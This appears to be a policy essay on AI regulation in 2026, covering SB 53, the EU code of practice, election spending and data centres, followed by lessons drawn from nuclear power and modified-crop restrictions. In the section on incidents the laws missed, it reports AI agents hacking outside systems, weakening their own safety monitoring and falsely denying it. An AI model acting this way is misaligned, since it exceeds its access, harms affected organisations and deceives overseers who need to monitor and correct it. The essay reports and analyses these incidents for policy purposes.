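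Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Other large donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic is a significant backer of the rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic has given millions more to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

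The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of this was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

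This race is poor evidence that voters reject AI safety or that the industry beat Bores simply by outspending him. The winner also supported AI safety, and Bores's supporters had nearly twice as much money as his opponents. Other politicians may still have noticed that the author of a frontier AI law attracted an $8 million campaign against him.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided competitive races. Less than a week before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to them. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

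The losses were less dramatic than some headlines suggested. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, including most of the money spent in the largest defeats. A network can also inflate its winning percentage by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

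A super PAC can also influence legislators without changing who wins. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency network's power in Congress came from members' fear of it, and that the defeats have reduced this fear. Leading the Future still has about $20 million, which is enough to worry a legislator in a close primary.

### Data centres, chatbots and accidents

On November 3, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures were in ten states. People were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

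Candidates took up the same complaints. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives examples from Texas, where Democrats won a Senate seat and the governorship. The new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on building data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, but neither proposal would change how a developer tests a model.

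It's hard to say how much opposition to data centres affected who won the 2026 midterms. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. But most people who voted Republican also opposed a data centre in their area. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

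AI in general mattered less to voters than data centres did. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, although half of them thought it was moving too fast. A new organisation launched by Bores commissioned the poll and had good reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

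The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% thought it was doing too little to regulate data centres. The two figures were also close within each party, at 86% and 88% among Democrats and 68% and 69% among Republicans, so many people may have been expressing a single complaint about the industry. On data centres, 71% said they didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said this of the national government. The published results include nothing about severe accidents, so a politician who read them would learn that voters want more regulation but not whether they want tests for loss of control.

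These figures suggest that voters worry more about other subjects, but a legislature can act on several concerns at once. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. In New York, Governor Hochul ordered a moratorium on data centres in the same year that she signed the final RAISE Act.

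The public's priorities may have affected the strength of these laws more than their number. People injured by a violation of California's chatbot law can sue the company, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Parents had told legislators about children who died after long conversations with chatbots, but there has been no AGI accident for anyone to testify about.

Opposition to data centres could still slow AGI development if enough places refuse them, because developers would have less computing power for training large models. This would give safety researchers more time, but it would delay careful and careless developers alike, and some of the construction would move elsewhere. A town could in principle make its permission depend on how a company tests its models, but a town concerned about electricity bills has little reason to consider this.

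### A year of California's law

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, longer than any other American law on frontier models. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of their safety assessments. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

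The law sets no standard for what these documents must contain, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer has to explain "whether and how" it manages catastrophic risks, so one that did very little could comply by saying so. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, but not to prove that they have done it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check, so it will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

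In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues defend the design of California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to a serious danger. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish their reasons, and gives officials some power to check. The researchers also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the state hears about enough serious incidents.

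Most of the published frameworks existed before SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2023, and Google published one in 2024, the year that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Comparing the number of frameworks before and after January 2026 would therefore show little change. Outside testing also began before the law, which requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

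SB 53 added a penalty for companies that break their promises. Companies had broken voluntary promises before. Wang and colleagues (2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*) scored sixteen companies' public conduct against their 2023 and 2024 commitments to the White House, and the average score was only about half of the possible points. In 2025, xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework and faced no consequences.

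An early test of the new penalty concerns OpenAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and then released new models without doing so. This may have violated SB 53, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI's promise was public, so publication did some good here. But the state can seek at most $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025), which is one thirty-thousandth of the private funding OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise this autumn.

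The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason. The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping an important promise in February 2026. The company had promised not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on, so competition is a more likely cause than fear of a fine.

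### The European code

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and the AI Act duties it explains took effect that August. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

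On paper, the safety chapter requires more than California does. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and the precautions taken. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or can't find qualified evaluators. A developer must make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

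xAI published its overdue framework in August 2025, about three weeks after agreeing to the code's safety chapter. The timing suggests that the code helped, but campaigners were also pressing xAI, and the company had already promised in Seoul to publish one.

Outsiders can't tell whether the code changed any decision about a model, because the most detailed reports go to the AI Office and aren't published. Companies' public disclosures did not obviously improve. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in late 2025, after the European duties had begun. The researchers had made the criteria stricter in between, which may account for some of the drop.

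The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. Neither the Commission nor California appears to have fined any developer under these rules.

### The incidents the laws missed

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A reporting duty should catch this kind of event, but California decided that it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

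The reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, had a broader definition. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model did something no user had asked for that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. The July hack might well have met that test. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says the narrower law was a mistake.

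This political choice had a technical consequence. If state officials are told only about escapes that hurt someone, they can't learn from the harmless ones that come first, which could warn them before anyone is hurt.

A month after the hack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The hack was an accident in which nobody was hurt, but it had influenced the company more than the law had.

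OpenAI has also disclosed incidents that no law seems to have required it to report. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). California, by contrast, keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides when. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal didn't know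 about the breach, so they could not investigate it or look for similar ones.

The American laws would not have fixed this. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it. If the breach had been reportable, the company would have had 15 days to tell California's emergency office, but SB 53 would not have required it to tell Australia. To limit the damage from such incidents, a law would also have to require developers to warn whoever their models attacked.

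On October 20 OpenAI described two cases that come closer to SB 53's definition. Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. National Law Review notes that SB 53 covers such deception even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. A company that can't explain its model's behaviour is poorly placed to judge that, and it has some reason to decide that no report is due.

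Comparing companies by their disclosures would be unfair to the more open ones. OpenAI's 19 cases may mean that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, that it looks harder, or that it publishes more of what it finds. If newspapers and customers treat the number as a measure of danger, other companies will learn to publish less. A law requiring every developer to report the same kinds of event would remove this disadvantage.

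### The September call for a slowdown

Some pressure on developers has not involved the law. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The heads of competing companies had rarely agreed in public on anything so much against their own interests.

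Anthropic has done the most since then, with its 14-day wait and its postponed training run. The other companies have mainly signed the White House accord and made proposals. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in use the same month. The companies may have trained these models before September, so they don't prove that the call failed. Amodei's main worry was also the use of AI to build its successors, and nobody outside the companies can see whether that work has slowed down.

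The developers also disagree about what to limit. On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

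Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The limit would then be a proxy rule with much the same fault as a compute threshold, even though some of the best-informed people in the industry proposed it. Technical knowledge helped Kaplan find the fault within days, but it did not give the companies a better measure that both accept.

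In Han and colleagues' model, a promise to slow down helps only if a company expects a penalty for breaking it or can see that its rivals are keeping it. Otherwise, each company still earns more by racing. The White House's instruction to hire outside auditors by December 31 could help companies see whether their rivals are keeping such a promise. Observers will soon be able to check which companies obeyed the instruction.

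It isn't clear how much the public influenced the September call. The executives spoke after a summer in which agents escaped, more than a thousand of their own employees signed an open letter, and polls showed majorities in favour of slowing down. They also knew elections were coming. Any of these could have persuaded them, and so could the evidence inside their own companies.

### Paperwork and decisions

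A developer can produce a document without doing anything differently. The known changes of 2026 look like this when sorted by whether someone had to make a different decision about a model:

| Change | Type | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish safety frameworks | Paperwork | California's law, though most already had one |
| They send California summaries of risks from internal use | Paperwork | California's law |
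| OpenAI publishes cases of misbehaving agents | Disclosure | The company's choice |
| Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Decision | Export-control letter |
| Anthropic adds a stricter filter to Fable 5 | Decision | Talks with the government after the letter |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | Decision | The company's choice |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model | Decision | The company's choice |

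None of the four known decisions came from a law on frontier AI. The government forced two of them using a power designed for exports, and Anthropic made the other two after its chief executive called for a slowdown. Three of the four may have made an accident less likely. The fourth, the shutdown, is harder to judge because it also took a defensive tool away from people repairing software.

The table may understate what the laws have done, since it can include only changes that became public. A manager who has to sign a report on a model's risks may first order another test or delay the model's release for a week, and nobody outside the company would hear of it. SB 53 also protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. If this makes managers less willing to ignore a warning, that effect would not appear in public documents either.

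### What nobody can measure yet

No AI safety law has been in force long enough to show whether it prevents severe accidents. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for four, and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January. There was no AGI catastrophe before or after these laws were passed, which would be expected if the laws worked, but also if they did nothing and the danger in any one year was low.

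Counting smaller incidents is more practical, but the count depends on what share of them companies report. Suppose developers have 40 escapes a year and report a quarter of them, so the public hears of 10. A new law then reduces the escapes to 30 and raises the share reported to 80%. The public now hears of 24, so the law appears to have more than doubled the number of escapes, even though it reduced them by a quarter.

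Even a large improvement after a law can be a coincidence. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display their hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%, and their study became a standard argument for disclosure. Using more data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that the fall was explained by the end of a salmonella outbreak that had begun in Southern California before the grades appeared. They found no good evidence that the grades had prevented illness.

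Those researchers could compare Los Angeles with other counties and had thousands of hospital admissions to count. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and California's law covers nearly all the American ones at once, which leaves no similar group without the law to compare them with. The developers also changed their models, their safeguards and their use of AI in research during the same months, so a fall in incidents in 2027 could have several causes besides the law.

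## When public fear of a technology did harm: nuclear power and modified crops

Because frontier AI laws are new, people on both sides argue from older technologies. Critics of regulation most often cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Governments restricted both because they frightened the public, although most specialists considered them fairly safe, and economists have since tried to estimate how many deaths the restrictions caused.

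### Deaths per unit of electricity

In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data compared energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity produced. One TWh is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
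| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, though Ritchie counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. The World Health Organization has projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Using that number would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.07, and coal's would still be several hundred times higher.

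When a technology's disasters are rare, its average death rate depends on whether one has happened yet. Nearly all the hydropower deaths in the table come from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China. An analyst in 1974 would have ranked hydropower close to wind. AGI has no record, so nobody can calculate a comparable death rate for it.

### Germany after Fukushima

Nuclear plants produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity in 2010, when Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lifetimes. The Fukushima accident in Japan began on March 11, 2011, and an estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. Merkel took eight of the seventeen reactors offline almost at once, and by May her government had decided to close them all by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

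In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, prices, weather and power plant output from 2010 to 2017. They used it to predict what each plant would have produced with and without the nuclear closures. On average, the closures removed 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, gas plants 8.3 TWh more, and net imports were 10.2 TWh higher. Germany's total coal output stayed roughly level in these years, so the harm came from coal plants that would otherwise have run less.

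The researchers combined each plant's extra output, its emissions, and existing estimates of the health damage from about 400 large European coal plants. They estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Ritchie's averages give a similar result. At those rates, the extra hard coal and gas would kill about 720 people a year, not counting deaths from lignite, the dirtiest coal.

People who quote the 1,100 figure usually understate its uncertainty. The damage estimates for the coal plants came from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the damage using air pollution monitors near the plants, and got $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. That corresponds to about 540 deaths at the value they placed on a life. This method probably misses some deaths, because it assumes that only people within 20 kilometres of a plant breathe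 its pollution.

Jarvis and colleagues published a revised version in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022. It puts the total social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, compared with about $12 billion in the working paper. It still attributes most of the cost to deaths from air pollution, but its abstract does not include a death count. Several hundred to about 1,100 deaths a year is therefore a safer summary than 1,100 alone.

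Defenders of the phase-out say it also made Germany build wind and solar power faster. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that this lowered the price of clean technology worldwide, and that the closures did not raise carbon emissions once such effects are included. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures led to an extra 30 TWh of renewable electricity a year, their estimate of the annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Deschenes reports in *Out of phase* (2022) that the extra coal burning continued through 2019.

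The harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out may have been temporary. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a weighted mix of other European countries whose combined emissions had followed the same path before the phase-out. Germany's carbon emissions from fossil fuels were higher for years after 2011, but the gap closed by 2023 as renewables grew. The phase-out still caused deaths in the meantime. If Germany would have built many of the same wind farms without it, they could have replaced coal sooner.

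Some critics of the phase-out exaggerate its harm. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) attribute 24,000 deaths to the closures. They wrote for the Anthropocene Institute and WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power. They assume that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear output up to 2023, whereas in Jarvis and colleagues' model hard coal replaced a little over half and imports about a fifth.

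### Could the accident risk have justified it?

Closing a reactor also removes the chance that it melts down. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a German accident would have to be for the policy to break even. They assumed that the closures ended nuclear power ten years early, which reduced nuclear output over 21 years at a total cost of $250 billion. A Fukushima-sized accident costs up to $750 billion, so the chance of one in those 21 years would have to be about a third.

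The real chance was much lower. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world within 50 years. The 2017 version lengthened this to between 60 and 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were as dangerous as the average reactor, even the 50-year figure gives Germany only about a 1% chance of such an accident over 21 years. The break-even chance is a little under 10% even at the lowest published cost of the phase-out, €3 billion a year.

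The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an accident worse than Fukushima. In Wheatley and colleagues' records, Fukushima caused more than half of all the damage from nuclear accidents, so the next accident to exceed it might be several times larger. But at a 1% chance, an accident would have to cost roughly $7 trillion for the phase-out to break even. Wheatley and colleagues, who take nuclear risk seriously, warn that attention to it can distract from the millions of deaths from air pollution.

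The German public misjudged the relative dangers of nuclear power and coal. In a 2015 survey, 81% supported phasing out nuclear power. Harm from coal is harder to attribute than harm from a meltdown, because nobody can trace a particular heart attack to a particular coal plant. Public fear explains why Germany gave up nuclear power, but not why it closed reactors before coal plants. Politicians chose that order, and many voters who wanted nuclear power gone wanted renewables to replace it.

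Merkel had consulted two groups in 2011. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of specialists, found the German plants better protected against flooding and power cuts than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission that included clergy and social scientists recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade because it believed less risky alternatives existed. Some people propose a similar division of work between the public and specialists for AGI. In Germany it went wrong because the ethics commission's judgement depended on a factual question about what would replace the reactors.

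Organised groups pushed in the same direction. The Green Party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, and the Social Democrats had long been close to the coal miners' unions. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues quote a 2014 letter in which Sigmar Gabriel, the energy minister, wrote that "we cannot simultaneously quit nuclear energy and coal-based power generation". The four companies that owned the reactors objected, but they also owned coal plants, whose profits rose. By the time the last reactors closed in 2023, most Germans wanted to keep nuclear power, so public fear can't explain the final closures.

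### Japan's cold winters

Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Utilities bought more imported coal, gas and oil, and household electricity became more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi asked whether people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly.

Each region of Japan had a single electricity company, and the government had to approve its prices. Regions had relied on nuclear power for between zero and 44% of their electricity, so prices rose by different amounts and at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose 38% in Tokyo and 15% around Hiroshima. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of prices from the effects of nationwide events, such as a bad flu season.

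They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014 and found that a 10% rise in the price of electricity reduced its use by about 3%, with a larger response in winter than in summer. Each additional day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7%, compared with a mild day. Freezing weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. These extra deaths were mostly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to worsen. There was no such pattern in mild weather, as one would expect if reduced heating were the cause.

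By this estimate, higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities hold 28% of Japan's population. If people elsewhere have similar winters and respond to prices in the same way, the national total is over 4,500 deaths over those four years. The journal version and a later revision of the text give the same totals.

An early version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concluded in its abstract that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published version keeps this comparison in the text but not in the abstract. The comparison depends on what counts as a death from the accident. Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation, and 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The total is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths they attribute to the shutdown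 in the cities they studied. The shutdown looks deadlier than the accident and evacuation together only if the extrapolation from those cities to the whole country is right.

World oil prices, which affect Japanese electricity bills, also peaked during these years, so the shutdown may not explain the whole price rise. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the smoke of burning more fossil fuel.

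The Japanese public had better grounds for distrust than the German public. In 2012 an investigation for Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. A new regulator then wrote stricter rules on earthquakes and tsunamis, and no reactor restarted until August 2015. Some of the delay therefore made real safety work possible. The officials' avoidable mistake was failing to protect people from the consequences. They could, for example, have helped elderly households more with their heating bills.

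### What fear did to American reactors

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Confusing instruments led operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and researchers have not found clear evidence that it harmed anyone's health. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter concluded that the industry and its regulator had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it.

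The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Specialists designed these sensible responses to what had gone wrong, but public alarm gave the NRC the political support to impose them.

The industry also began inspecting itself. Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to examine and grade each plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of the other utilities, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competitors accepted this because another meltdown anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country,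 which gave each company a reason to worry about the worst one.

Even so, peer pressure needed the backing of a government regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left. The White House accord on AI has outside auditors but no regulator that can close a company's operation for ignoring the auditors.

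American plants became more reliable. The average plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the NRC, the institute or the owners' wish to sell more electricity. Inspectors still missed some problems. In 2002, during an inspection that the NRC had let the owner postpone, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

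Whether the new rules also made nuclear power too expensive to build is still disputed. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that the median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the accident was 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier. But costs had been rising since the late 1960s, and utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity had slowed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. The two explanations overlap, because rules can also raise soft costs, as when a late change leaves workers waiting.

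### Safer reactors and a less safe country

Pressure on the nuclear industry may have made each reactor safer but caused more deaths overall. Suppose new rules cut nuclear power's death rate from 0.3 to 0.03 per TWh, saving 27 lives for every 100 TWh generated. If the cost of the rules makes utilities generate just two of those 100 TWh from coal instead, the coal kills 49 people. The rules would cause more deaths than they prevent if they shifted more than about 1% of output from nuclear to coal.

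This happened on a small scale in 1985, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, shut two nuclear plants over safety problems. Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all of the lost output, particle pollution rose, and babies weighed less at birth near the coal plants that had expanded the most.

The harm from delaying AGI would depend on what people used in the meantime. If they used today's AI models and human researchers, the main loss would be slower progress, including later medicines. The equivalent of burning coal in place of nuclear power would be a less careful developer building AGI first. Old models could do similar harm on a smaller scale. If approval takes two years, hospitals and power companies will keep using models with known faults while a better-protected one awaits approval.

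Precaution is also much easier to justify for AGI because the possible accident is so much larger, provided that delay reduces the danger. Suppose AGI would save five million lives a year, and an accident would kill all eight billion people. A rule that delays AGI by one year then saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The German phase-out had to prevent a one-in-three or one-in-ten chance of disaster to do the same. Engineers could measure the danger from coal and estimate the danger from reactors, but nobody can yet show how much safer a year's delay would make AGI.

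### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, though it never passed a law to stop them. Companies applied, and the EU's scientific committees often judged the crops safe, but member governments would not let the approvals go through. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said openly that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" but did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

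Later evidence has not supported the fear. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no sign that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%.

Europeans had plenty of food, so the moratorium mainly cost them money and led to some extra spraying. Poorer countries may have lost more. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Its government cited health concerns and the danger that the grain would spread to local fields and hurt future exports to Europe. Aid agencies found other food for many people, and nobody has produced a reliable count of deaths from the refusal.

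Public opinion, organised groups and officials all helped cause the moratorium. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned hard against the crops, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their shelves. But people had a recent reason to doubt official assurances. During an epidemic of "mad cow disease", British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably infected people. The ministers who blocked the crops made the clearest error, since they delayed decisions without offering evidence of danger. Earlier officials had made those ministers' task harder by promising safety they couldn't guarantee. An AI regulator that endorses a weak test could provoke the same distrust.

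In surveys in the United States, France and Germany, Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. People who know more about AI, by contrast, tend to want more regulation of it.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families eat little but rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version in 2000, and supporters have blamed the crop's slow progress on fearful regulators ever since.

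The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice is in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman. They calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life because of a decade of delay, in a measure that also counts years of blindness and illness. In their model, the delay made sense only if the government thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year. They interpreted this sum as a measure of the opponents' power.

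The calculation assumes farmers could have grown the rice from the early 2000s if governments had allowed it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005, but breeders still had to cross it into varieties that local farmers wanted. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines spent years on one line and dropped it after field trials ending in 2013 showed disappointing yields. Indian researchers got stunted plants when they crossed the same line into a popular local variety. The institute did not apply for approval in the Philippines until 2017. If there was no suitable rice to approve for most of that decade, neither officials nor campaigners can have caused most of the loss.

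Potrykus answers that regulation slowed the research as well as the approval. Scientists waited years for permission to plant outdoors. Regulators also wanted a separate safety file for each insertion of the genes, so researchers had to commit to one insertion early, and an unlucky choice set them back years. This is plausible, and it means the date of an application is a poor measure of when regulation began to matter, but it doesn't show that the rice would have been ready in 2002.

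The scientists also damaged their own cause. In 2008 researchers fed Golden Rice to children in China without properly telling the parents that it was genetically modified. The trial suggested that the rice was a good source of vitamin A, but the journal that published the results retracted the paper in 2015 over the lack of consent.

Golden Rice also had better substitutes than nuclear power did. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules. Capsules don't reach every child and somebody has to pay for them each year, so the rice could still have helped.

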